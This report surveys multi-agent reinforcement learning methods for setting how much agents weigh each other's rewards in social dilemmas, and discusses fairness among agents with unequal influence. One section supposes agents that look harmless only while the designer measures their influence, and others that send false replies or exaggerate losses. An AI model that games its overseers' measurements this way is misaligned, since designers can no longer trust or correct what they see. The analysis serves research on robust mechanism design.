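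A simulated election gives another reason to doubt that the final weights track influence. Two parties with two candidates each compete for one office, and candidates in the same party can damage each other with negative advertising. After training, each candidate gave a weight of about 0.46 to its party colleague's loss and 0.04 to each opponent's. The weights between opponents stayed small even though opponents in a zero-sum contest clearly affect each other. The weights seem to end up larger between agents that can benefit from compromise.

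Agents that learn by reinforcement can't calculate these slopes. Instead, each agent changes its shares slightly at random, keeps the change for a few rounds of training and compares its return with that of the previous trial. If the return has fallen, it moves its shares the opposite way. In Coins and Cleanup, however, Gemp and colleagues set ε to 100, so an agent moved away from almost every change it tried. It moved only slightly less far if the change had worked. The useful part of each step is small compared with the random part, and differences in influence would take many trials to show up in the weights.

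D3C still worked in these games. In Coins, returns came close to those of agents trained on the total reward, although pairs sometimes went back to taking each other's coins before cooperating again. In Cleanup, when agents were trained on the total reward, three harvested while the other two cleaned and earned nothing, whereas D3C agents took turns and all earned something. But the agents in both games had the same abilities, so neither result shows what happens when some agents have much more influence than others.

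Gemp and colleagues also tried letting each agent choose how much of the others' losses to take on. This made no significant progress in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They think it could work in principle, but only if the information in another agent's loss helps an agent enough to offset the loss it takes on. An influential agent with nothing to gain from its neighbours has no such reason to take on their losses.

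### A rule that follows earnings

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *SA-IGA*, use a simpler rule. Each agent has a social attitude w between 0 and 1 and maximises

(1 − w) · own payoff + w · average payoff of all agents

After each round, the attitude changes in proportion to the agent's lead over the average:

w ← w + α · (own payoff − average payoff)

where α is a learning rate. An agent that earns more than the average becomes more social, and one that earns less becomes more selfish. This protects an agent from exploitation, because being exploited pushes its payoff below the average and its attitude towards zero. In the practical version of the method, an agent only needs to know its own reward and the group's average.

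The rule does not include influence. Suppose a gatekeeper gains one sack by shutting the gate, and the neighbour loses five sacks as a result. The table compares a gatekeeper with poor soil and one with rich soil.

| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| Harvests with the gate open (gatekeeper, neighbour) | 3, 10 | 13, 10 |
| Harvests with the gate shut (gatekeeper, neighbour) | 4, 5 | 14, 5 |
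| Gatekeeper's lead over the average, gate open | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| Gatekeeper's lead over the average, gate shut | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| Final social attitude | 0 | 1 |
| Gate | Shut | Open |

Each gatekeeper controls five sacks of the neighbour's harvest. With two agents, an agent with attitude w weights the other's payoff w/(2 − w) times as much as its own, so a gatekeeper opens the gate once w is above 1/3. Only the rich gatekeeper's w is that high. The rule therefore follows payoff advantage, which is the second of Demir and colleagues' reasons for varying φ, not the first.

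Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for two-player coordination games, where both players do better by matching their actions. If one player gets a higher payoff than the other at the outcome they settle on, that player can end up fully social and the other fully selfish, and this pair of preferences is stable.

In a symmetric game, the starting attitude matters a great deal, because players who behave alike earn the same and neither attitude changes. In Zhang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator earns 5 and mutual cooperation earns each player 3. Mutual cooperation is stable, by their theorem, when both attitudes are above 0.8, and mutual defection is stable when both are below 0.4. Their simulated players all learned to cooperate, but they started at 0.85, so the designer had already supplied most of their concern for each other.

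### Evolution, payments and a weight of 100

Evolution can also find the weights. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) gave agents a small neural network that turned every agent's smoothed rewards into an extra reward. The agents learned to play Cleanup and Harvest with this network held fixed, while a slower evolutionary process copied and altered the networks that did best.

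When each agent had its own network and met random partners, evolution favoured selfish agents, which did no better in Cleanup than agents with no network. Grouping cooperative agents together solved this. So did giving all five players in a game the same network and judging it by the group's total return, which worked as well as hand-tuned inequity aversion. The successful networks differed between games. In Cleanup, it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need something more complicated.

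A shared network needs some information about influence to give influential agents larger weights, but the networks of Wang and colleagues received only rewards. They could distinguish their own agent's reward from the others', but Wang and colleagues drew the co-players at random, so there was little evolutionary pressure to weight one co-player's reward differently from another's.

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) had agents learn to reward one another. An agent offers rewards for particular actions, waits until the recipients have learned from them, and then adjusts its offers according to how its own return has changed. In one game, a door worth 10 points opens only if another agent pulls a lever, which loses that agent 1 point. Agents learned to reward lever-pulling and together earned close to the maximum of 9 points. In Cleanup with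 two agents, one learned to clean, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

These payments depend on influence in a narrow sense, because an agent pays others for actions that help it only when payment changes what they do. A gatekeeper who would open the gate anyway gets nothing, however much the neighbour depends on the gate being opened. Agents can also use the payments to exploit others. When Yang and colleagues paired one of these agents with an ordinary learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent paid the learner to cooperate and then defected.

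Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, extended the selfishness level to two-player games played over time. They calculate it for each state in which players face a dilemma and take the highest value, so one state that allows gross exploitation can set the weight for the whole game. They could not do this for Cleanup and Harvest, which were too complex, so in training they set the weight on social welfare by hand and used the same weight for every agent. A weight of 100 noticeably improved the group's total reward. At that weight, each agent counts every other agent's reward at 99 per cent of its own, which is close to training everyone on the group's total.

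### When rewards change size

A weight that was right at the start of training can become wrong even if nobody's influence changes, just as MATE's fixed token becomes too small when rewards grow. Many learning algorithms rescale returns to keep training stable, but Altmann and colleagues (AAMAS 2026) point out that this doesn't help, because it rescales the incentive and the other rewards together and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

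Altmann and colleagues tested this by changing the size of all rewards during training in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and a twelve-agent Harvest, with 20 runs per method. In one test, rewards grew steadily to five times their original size while MATE's token stayed at 1. MATE kept its level of cooperation under this steady growth only in Harvest. Otherwise it deteriorated, sometimes to below the level of selfish learners. The learned payments of Yang and colleagues held up only in four-player Coins. DRIVE, whose transfers grow with the rewards, was barely affected, except for brief dips when rewards neared zero.

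The social drive modifier has the same weakness as a fixed token, because the normalised gaps it multiplies don't grow with the rewards. If every reward grew fivefold, a φ of 6 would have only the effect that a φ of 1.2 had before, once the agents' recorded highs and lows had adjusted to the new rewards. A plain additive weight doesn't have this problem, because the others' rewards grow along with the agent's own.

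DRIVE removes the problem of scale, but an agent's penalty depends only on its most exploited neighbour, so harming ten neighbours equally brings the same penalty as harming one. Altmann and colleagues chose this so that penalties wouldn't weaken as the group grew.

Other recent methods adapt different quantities. Willis and colleagues search for one level of sharing that applies to the whole group. Kim and Sycara adjust the agents' learning gradients, and *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) concerns punishment.

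### Estimating φ from influence on returns

A designer who wants φ to follow influence could estimate that influence during training, for example by training a separate network for each agent to predict that agent's return from the situation and all agents' actions.

1. Choose a fixed set of situations that covers the whole game, including ones the agents now rarely reach.
2. In each situation, vary agent i's action, hold the others' actions fixed and record the spread in each other agent's predicted return.
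3. Convert each spread into a common unit, such as the value of one apple to the agent affected.
4. Add up the spreads over the other agents and average over the situations. Call the result Iᵢ.
5. Set φᵢ = Iᵢ^κ / (the average of I^κ over all agents).

The last step keeps the average φ at 1, so changing κ only changes how φ is distributed. The table shows the result for agents A and B from the earlier example, who can reduce their partners' payoffs by 2 and 4, respectively.

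| κ | φ for A | φ for B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

A positive κ gives the influential agent more concern, as Demir and colleagues propose, while a negative κ gives it less, which fits the game theory when both agents face the same temptation. If a wide beam doubled an agent's influence in Harvest, Demir and colleagues' values of 6 and 4 would correspond to a κ of about 0.6.

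The designer could then train groups with different values of κ and keep the value that works best. This resembles Wang and colleagues' shared network, since all agents follow one rule, which is selected by the group's result. The designer would search over one number instead of a separate φ for each type of agent. The same predictions would show how much an agent gains from each harmful action, so the designer could also compare a rule based on the ratio of gain to harm (the appeal factor) with one based on harm alone. Nobody has yet reported trying this procedure, and it could fail in several ways.

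### Estimates that move with the policies

An agent's influence on returns depends on what the others are doing. Suppose the gate has been shut for so long that the neighbour has stopped planting. Opening it for a week would no longer change the harvest, so the gatekeeper's measured influence would be zero even though the damage was at its greatest. With a positive κ, φ would fall to zero too, and the gatekeeper would have no reason to open the gate long enough for the neighbour to start planting again.

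Predictions also get worse for actions that agents have stopped taking, as Yang and colleagues saw in Cleanup. Midway through training, the harvester's rewards clearly distinguished an agent that cleared waste from one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. After its real partner had learned to clean reliably, the harvester began rewarding misses as well. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harvester had stopped seeing failed attempts. In the lever game, enough random exploration kept the rewards accurate.

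To limit both problems, a designer could measure influence against policies saved at several stages of training and update φ rarely. Rare updates also give agents time to adapt to each set of weights before it changes. But they leave φ out of date for longer if influence really has changed, for example because an agent has gained control of a second gate.

### Agents that gain by appearing harmless

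If φ depends on measured influence, an agent may benefit from changing the measurement. Under inequity aversion, the social term is never positive, so lowering φ never reduces the agent's modified reward. If its normalised penalty averages 0.5 a step, lowering φ from 6 to 4 adds 1 point a step to its modified reward, equal to the reward for an apple. The agent could lower φ by staying out of range of the others whenever the designer measures influence, then returning to the orchard afterwards.

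Under an additive preference, the agent can instead gain by appearing powerful, because a larger weight on the others' rewards raises its modified reward when those rewards are positive. It might seek control of the gate just to increase the weight on the neighbour's harvest.

Whether agents would learn either trick depends on when φ changes. An ordinary reinforcement learner improves its return within one episode. Yang and colleagues found that such learners struggled to use payments whose effects appeared only in later episodes, and the same limitation should keep them from manipulating a φ that changes only between episodes. An agent that plans across episodes would not have this limitation. Selection could also produce the behaviour without planning. If a designer copies the agents with the highest modified rewards, those that happen to look harmless will spread.

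The closest analysis is Altmann and colleagues' discussion of agents that break DRIVE's rules. A defector that doesn't report its reward can escape its penalty for a while, but it gives up the benefits of the exchange. An agent that sends false replies can penalise neighbours that have done nothing wrong, which Altmann and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Penalties still reach every defector if each has at least one neighbour that follows the rules. Altmann and colleagues did not test agents that learn to deceive.

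A designer can make it harder for an agent to hide its influence by calculating that influence in a simulator, using situations the agent didn't choose. For example, the designer could place the agent at the gate and try every action, so that the result depends less on the agent's usual behaviour. D3C offers another safeguard because the affected agents set the weights from changes in their own losses. But an agent that exaggerated its losses could push them onto others, since, as Gemp and colleagues note, an agent can always force another to take on part of its loss.

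### Who chooses what the weights are for?

Even when the weights are learned, someone has to choose the objective. D3C reduces the total loss relative to the best possible total, Wang and colleagues select for the group's total return, and each of Yang and colleagues' agents gives rewards to others to raise its own return. Someone would also have to choose an objective for the search for κ.

Even the form of the objective matters. Adding the same constant to every agent's loss doesn't change anyone's incentives, but it can make the price of anarchy arbitrarily large or bring it close to 1. This is one reason Gemp and colleagues switched from a ratio to a difference in their experiments.

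They also derive a version of their bound for a designer who cares about the worst-off agent instead of the total. In the game where only player 1 can affect the other, player 1 minimises the total loss by sacrificing itself without limit, because each unit it loses saves player 2 slightly more than a unit. To minimise the larger of the two losses, it should instead not help at all, because any help leaves it worse off than player 2.

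## What can fairly be asked of agents with unequal influence?

The gate can be opened in different ways, and they place the loss on different people. If the gatekeeper puts enough weight on the neighbour's harvest, the gatekeeper gives up a sack and the neighbour keeps all ten. If the neighbour gives the gatekeeper a fifth of the harvest, the gatekeeper gains overall. Both arrangements solve the dilemma, so the choice between them depends on what is fair.

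### Three reasons to ask more of an agent

A designer might ask more of an agent because it can help others more, because it earns more, or because it causes more harm. These reasons often apply to the same agent, but not always. A gatekeeper with poor soil who always opens the gate can help more than anyone else, yet earns little and harms nobody. For a farmer with rich soil and no gate, only the higher earnings apply. A poor farmer who lets waste run into the channel does harm but has no special ability to help.

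Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions for people. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that people who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. This duty arises from the ability to help but is limited by the sacrifice required. David Miller, in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), considers the principle that the people most capable of fixing a bad situation should do so. Under this principle, the strongest swimmer should rescue a bather in trouble. But Miller points out that capability mixes how effective a person would be with how great a burden acting would place on them. The strongest swimmer may also be frightened.

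In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), Iris Marion Young treats power and privilege as separate considerations for people who take part in an unjust system. Shoppers in rich countries benefit from cheap clothes, but a single shopper has little power over the factories. In this report's terms, the shopper has a payoff advantage without much influence.

Harm differs from the other two because a duty not to harm others can apply to everyone with the same strength, and an influential agent will still be responsible for more harm when it breaks that duty. As the game theory showed, a single weight on other agents' losses already produces a larger penalty for a larger harm. This is no reason to ask more of an agent that could do great harm but never does.

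### The tax analogy

Demir and colleagues motivate their approach with an analogy to taxation. Taxing everyone the same amount weighs most heavily on the poor, so a fairer system, such as progressive taxation, takes ability to pay into account. They add that people with greater influence on society are often expected to contribute more, through taxes, leadership or adherence to social norms.

The first half of this argument applies to income but not to influence. A dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a rich person can give up more dollars for the same sacrifice, but having more influence doesn't make giving any easier. A progressive tax would take little from the gatekeeper with poor soil, while a social weight tied to influence would require a large sacrifice from it.

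A closer analogy for influence is a tax on pollution. Every factory pays the same rate per tonne, so the factory that pollutes most pays the most. An additive social preference with one weight for all agents works the same way. Also giving influential agents a larger φ is like charging large polluters a higher rate per tonne. That needs a further argument, such as that their mistakes are especially harmful.

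Even for income, the comparison with taxation needs two qualifications. First, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent values its hundredth apple as much as its first, so giving up an apple is no easier for a high earner than for a low earner. Second, a tax raises money that a government can spend on others, whereas the penalty from a social term helps other agents only if it changes what the penalised agent learns to do.

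The modifiers that Demir and colleagues used aren't progressive either. As a share of what each agent earns per item, φ under inequity aversion is the same for all agents in Coins and larger for the low earners in Harvest.

Actual taxes can also have unintended effects. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a simulated economy in which an AI planner set income tax for agents with different building skills. The planner aimed for both high output and equal incomes. Taxing the richer agents lowered the price of building materials, which reduced the income of the less skilled agents who gathered and sold them. Some agents also learned to shift income from one tax year to another. If φ depended on measured influence, agents could have a similar reason to hide their influence.

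### Six standards in one donation game

In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) analyse a game in which two players differ in how much they can help each other. In each round, X can give up 1 point so that Y gains 3, and Y can give up 1 point so that X gains 2. The table lists X's payoff first.

| | Y donates | Y withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **X donates** | 1, 2 | −1, 3 |
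| **X withholds** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

X has more influence on returns, but ends up with less when both donate, because the benefit of X's influence goes to Y. If X donates in a fraction x of rounds and Y in a fraction y, their average payoffs are

X's payoff = 2y − x, and Y's payoff = 3x − y

A designer could judge the outcome by any of the following standards. Equal payoffs, equal sacrifice and equal position in range each allow several outcomes, including some in which the players hardly help each other. For these three standards, the table gives the outcome with the largest total.

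| Standard | Definition | X donates | Y donates | Payoffs (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | The sum of the payoffs is as high as possible | Always | Always | 1, 2 |
| Equal payoffs | Both earn the same | 75% of rounds | Always | 1.25, 1.25 |
| Equal sacrifice | Both pay the same cost | Always | Always | 1, 2 |
| Equal position in range | Both are equally far between their own worst and best possible payoffs | 92% of rounds | Always | 1.08, 1.77 |
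| Proportional fairness | No other outcome brings percentage gains that outweigh the percentage losses | Always | Always | 1, 2 |
| Concern for the worst-off | The lowest payoff is as high as possible | 75% of rounds | Always | 1.25, 1.25 |

Under the normalised rewards of Demir and colleagues, two agents are equal when they are equally far up their own payoff ranges. X's payoffs run from −1 to 2 and Y's from −1 to 3. When both always donate, X is two thirds of the way up its range and Y is three quarters of the way up. X has to donate slightly less often to close this small gap.

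*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) applies proportional fairness, which originated in telecommunications, to social dilemmas. Moving from full cooperation to equal payoffs would raise X's payoff by 25 per cent and lower Y's by 37.5 per cent. Y's percentage loss is larger than X's percentage gain, so full cooperation is the proportionally fair outcome. It also has the largest product of payoffs, known as Nash welfare (2, compared with 1.56 for equal payoffs).

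X, the more influential player, does not donate more often than Y under any of these standards, and it donates less under three of them. If X also receives an extra 2 points every round from elsewhere, its influence stays the same, but equal payoffs and concern for the worst-off now both require X to donate in every round and Y in only two thirds of them, which gives each a payoff of 2.33. Equal position in range gives the same answer as before, because the extra income shifts X's whole range. So unequal effort under these standards depends on what the players earn or could earn, and greater influence alone doesn't mean that a player owes more.

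Asking one player to donate less is also a wasteful way to equalise payoffs. If both always donate and Y then gives X half a point, each ends up with 1.5 instead of 1.25. The waste is unavoidable only if the players can't transfer what they earn.

### What one player can enforce

Dimou and McAvoy study fairness that a player can secure for itself, rather than fairness imposed by a designer. They ask which relationships between the two players' payoffs one player can guarantee, on average, whatever the other does. They distinguish equality, where both players earn the same, from what they call fairness, where the payoffs to players X and Y lie on the line from (0, 0), when neither donates, to (1, 2), when both donate. On this line, Y earns twice as much as X, which in this game happens exactly when both donate equally often.

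Suppose another round follows with probability 0.9. X can guarantee equality by withholding in the first round, then donating with probability 5/6 after each round in which Y donated and never after a round in which Y withheld. Because the game may end before X can respond, X donates three quarters as often as Y, so the two earn the same on average. A selfish Y does best by donating every time, since its own payoff rises with its donations. Under Dimou and McAvoy's formula, X can make this kind of guarantee whenever the chance of another round is at least 0.75, which corresponds to an average game length of at least four rounds.

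X can't guarantee their version of fairness in the same way. To match Y's donations exactly, including the one X must wait a round to answer, X would have to donate with probability 1/0.9 after each one, which is impossible. Such matching is possible only in a game that never ends.

Dimou and McAvoy's conditions also imply that Y can't guarantee equal payoffs. If X always donates, Y earns more than X even when Y donates every round. So only X, the more influential player, can guarantee equal payoffs, and it does so by giving less. Their analysis assumes that the players see each other's actions without error, and it doesn't show that learning agents would find these strategies.

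### Who pays when agents learn

In larger groups, someone has to do the unrewarded work, and experiments that report only total reward don't show which agents do it. Mohamed and colleagues measured how this work was divided among five identical agents in Cleanup. The table compares agents that add the others' true rewards to their own with agents that use two of the self-referenced methods, in which an agent uses a model of its own rewards to judge how others are doing.

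| Social preference | Apples eaten by the group | Return of the poorest agent | Share of cleaning by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds others' true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 96% |
| Adds self-referenced estimates, used in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 89% |
| Inequity aversion with self-referenced estimates and predicted future rewards | 1,353 | 252 | 51% |

If the work were divided equally, any two agents would do 40 per cent of the cleaning. The most productive group split into eaters and cleaners, and its richest agent ate a third of the apples while cleaning almost nothing. Agents using inequity aversion with self-referenced estimates produced about 12 per cent fewer apples than this group, but each ate roughly a fifth of them.

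The self-referenced estimates alone don't explain this. Agents that used the same kind of estimates to add the others' outcomes to their own reward also split into eaters and cleaners. A preference for a high total gives an agent no reason to care who does the cleaning. The division was even more lopsided in Harvest, where one agent in the highest-producing group of seven ate about 560 of the 657 apples.

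The same problem is easier to see in Escape Room, the lever game that Yang and colleagues used. With five agents, at least three must pull the lever at once, and every agent at the door then earns 10 points. The best possible total is 17. Groups that solved the game settled into fixed roles, so the same two agents earned 10 every time and the other three lost 1.

Mohamed and colleagues then had each agent keep a running average of its own past returns and its estimates of everyone else's. An agent that has been ahead gives less weight to its own further gains. In the version with inequity aversion, agents went from fixed roles to shared ones in all eight training runs. The poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, but the group's total fell to about 13.

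Most of the loss comes from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever first with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three will pull 18 per cent of the time, which is what Mohamed and colleagues observed. Replacing the private ledgers with one shared record of true returns made little difference. The agents already had enough information about who had contributed in the past, but had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

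The ledger also has to start late. If it operates from the beginning, it discounts the gains of the first agent to earn anything, and cooperation never starts. In Cleanup, none of the 24 versions tried improved on the same learner without a ledger by enough to justify a full test. Cleaning is continuous work, so it is harder to divide into turns than pulling a lever.

These agents all had the same abilities, so any of them could take over the less rewarding role. Suppose instead that one of the five agents in Escape Room is strong enough to hold the lever alone. If that agent always pulls, the other four can leave and the group earns 39 points. If it takes a turn at the door, three others must pull and the total drops to 17. Strict rotation would therefore lose the group 22 points each time it relieved the most influential member. Leaving the strong agent at the lever and sharing the points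 equally would give everyone 7.8.

### Building fairness into the objective

A designer can also include a fairness standard in what the agents maximise. Xu and colleagues do this with logarithms. Agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + α · Σⱼ log Vⱼ

where V is an agent's expected return and the sum runs over the other agents. During learning, the method divides each agent's gains and losses by that agent's expected return. If a co-player expects only 2 points, losing one of them counts five times as much as the same loss for a co-player who expects 10. Influence still matters, because an agent learns only from returns it can change, but the weight on each co-player depends on how little that co-player has.

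This can shift the burden between players. Under an additive preference, X needs a weight of 1/3 on Y's payoff to keep donating in the game above, and Y needs 1/2 on X's. Under a logarithmic preference, with 2 added to every payoff so that the logarithms exist, X and Y need almost the same α, 0.21 and 0.20. Y has less influence, but X is poorer, so Y's donation counts for more.

The result depends on where the scale starts. Xu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation in a symmetric dilemma with positive payoffs is stable once α reaches

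(log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

where R is again the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being exploited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of 0.16, while adding 10 gives 0.28. Neither change affects anyone's temptation or anyone's influence. A designer therefore has to decide what counts as having nothing before using this method.

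Xu and colleagues tested it in Cleanup with seven agents. When every agent maximised the sum of the logarithms, the group ate about 120 apples per episode and divided them fairly evenly. When every agent maximised the ordinary total, the group ate about 40 and only two agents harvested. But training lasted just 300,000 steps, compared with 5 million in the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, where adding up the others' true rewards produced the largest harvest. The agents who maximised the total may have needed longer. With the stronger of the two learning algorithms, groups with an α of 0.7 ate the most apples, and those with an α of 1, meaning full concern for others, ate the fewest.

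Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use one formula to cover several of these standards:

u = (α · Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − α) · Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the future returns of the agent and its partner (not the payoff R above), α sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it dislikes inequality. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum. As ρ approaches zero it becomes a weighted product, as in proportional fairness, and at very large negative values only the lower return counts. In the donation game with equal weights, full cooperation scores highest until ρ falls to about −0.6. Below that, X donates less often, approaching 75 per cent of rounds. A designer can therefore care quite a lot about inequality and still want both players to donate every time.

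Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to fire the cleaning beam failed. With influence-dependent preferences, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents and none for agents that tried to maximise the pair's total reward. Pairs with influence-dependent preferences earned about 310 points per episode, while pairs that tried to maximise the total earned about 180 with nearly as much cleaning.

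They then changed α and ρ separately. Greater concern for the partner's return increased the amount of cleaning, while greater dislike of inequality spread the cleaning more evenly and barely changed the amount. The social drive modifier uses one number to control both effects. A designer could instead use the weight on others to get the work done and a separate setting to divide it among the agents. However, Wei and colleagues gave every agent the same preferences, and they warn that this choice needs particular care when payoffs are asymmetric.

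### What people voted for

People's judgments are another kind of evidence. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI system to divide a shared fund in a way that players would vote for. Groups of four played ten-round games. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, or 10 coins in the equal version. Players chose how many to put into the fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them.

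The researchers compared the AI's rule with three familiar ones. The first gives everyone an equal share of the fund. The second pays players in proportion to the coins they contributed. The third pays them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so a player who gives 2 coins out of 2 receives as much as one who gives 10 out of 10.

Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything. The fund grows to 25.6 coins. Payment by coins gives the richest player 16 and the others 3.2 each. The other two rules give everyone 6.4, so the richest player loses 3.6 coins by taking part. If the richest player contributes nothing under payment by fraction, that player ends with 10 coins and the others with 3.2 each. In the experiments, the richest player's contributions stayed flat under this rule when the others had only 2 or 4 coins, while the poorer players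 learned to contribute more.

The AI's rule also paid mainly by the fraction contributed, but gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. In votes by 2,508 people, it won 66 per cent of the vote against equal shares, 61 per cent against payment by coins and 54.5 per cent against payment by fraction. When starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47 per cent against payment by fraction, which was not a reliable difference.

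A further test compared the original rule with one that a similar AI system had learned from simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When starting amounts were unequal, this rival rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest. Real players still preferred the original rule, by 57 per cent to 43. Under the rival rule, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone.

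These votes support asking people to contribute according to their means, provided that the rule doesn't drive away the player with the most to give. They are weak evidence about influence by itself, because the player with 10 coins is both the richest and the most able to help. An experiment could separate wealth from the ability to help by giving players equal endowments but different productivities, as Hauser and colleagues did in one treatment, and then letting them vote. The votes also reflect what players expected to earn, so the winning rule isn't necessarily fair.

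### Conscientious agents are easy to exploit

Asking more of the influential agent can let its partner exploit it. Suppose a designer of the donation game gives X a weight of 0.6 on its partner's payoff and Y a weight of 0.4, because X has more influence. X donates, since 0.6 × 3 is more than the cost of 1, but Y withholds, since 0.4 × 2 is less than 1. X ends up with −1 and Y with 3. Swapping the weights would make both players donate.

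Large sacrifices raise the same problem even when nobody is free-riding. Xu and colleagues give the example of a healthy person who donates a kidney to a stranger. The donation saves the stranger's life and the donor loses much less, so total welfare rises, but few people think anyone can fairly demand it. Singer's principle faces a similar objection because it limits sacrifice only by comparison with what is at stake for others, so a person who can help many strangers could face one demand after another.

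The designer can respond by making an agent's concern for others depend on whether they contribute. X's strategy for enforcing equality rewards a partner who donates and gives nothing to one who doesn't. The rule that won the votes in Koster and colleagues' experiment also withheld money from free riders. By contrast, Wei and colleagues report that their agents tended not to punish free riders, and they count this as a limitation.

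Conditional concern must still distinguish agents that won't contribute from those that can't. The farmer at the end of the channel, who has no effect on anyone else's harvest, would get nothing from a gatekeeper who only repaid help. Measuring contributions as a fraction of what each agent has solves part of this problem, because a player who has two coins and gives both has given all they can. But the fraction is undefined for a player with no coins. A designer who thinks the farmer should have water needs to guarantee a minimum share that doesn't depend on contributions.

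### A poor record can look like low potential

The normalised rewards of Demir and colleagues compare each agent only with its own record, which can hide mistreatment. As an extreme case, suppose that in the donation game X has sometimes donated and Y never has, so X has received −1 or 0 and Y has received 3 or 0. When both withhold, X gets its best result so far and scores 1, while Y gets its worst and scores 0. Inequity aversion then treats X, the exploited player, as ahead and penalises it for no longer letting Y exploit it.

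Experience can correct the mistake. If Y donates just once while X withholds, X's best result rises to 2 and Y's worst falls to −1. A payoff of zero then scores 1/3 for X and 1/4 for Y. But an agent that joins an established group, or learns only from records of how others have treated it, may never see such a round.

A designer who knows the game can replace an agent's record with what the agent could earn if everyone cooperated. This removes the effect of past exploitation but still takes the limits of the agent's situation as given. If a farmer can never harvest more than 5 sacks because someone else received all the good land, a range of 0 to 5 makes that division look neutral. The ledger in Escape Room compares agents' returns with one another, so an agent that always does badly stays visibly behind. But it would also treat a harmless difference in pay as a debt, which normalisation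 was meant to prevent. Which comparison is fairer depends on why the agents' prospects differ, and that can't be determined from rewards alone.

### Whose sacrifice is it?

Fairness between agents has practical consequences for people when the agents act on their behalf. A poor outcome for a delivery robot or a trading program can mean a late parcel or a financial loss for its owner. If agents that collect apples in a grid act for nobody and have no welfare of their own, a low return harms nobody, and the designer is free to choose whichever division produces the highest total return.

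The same results can then be fair or unfair depending on who owns the agents. If one company runs all five agents in Escape Room, it collects 17 points however the agents divide the roles, and using a ledger to rotate the roles would reduce its return by about a quarter for no benefit. If five people own one agent each, fixed roles mean that three of them lose points every time so that the other two can gain. If one person owns the three agents that always pull the lever and another owns the two that leave, rotating roles among each owner's agents would change nothing for either owner.

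Ownership also changes the three reasons for asking more. An agent may be influential because its owner could afford a better one, in which case a larger contribution fits the owner's ability to pay. But the agent that controls the gate may belong to the poorest farmer on the channel. Making that agent more considerate would put the burden on someone who has little to spare and may never have agreed to it. The other farmers could still ask for the gate to stay open, but they would have good reason to pay the farmer for it.
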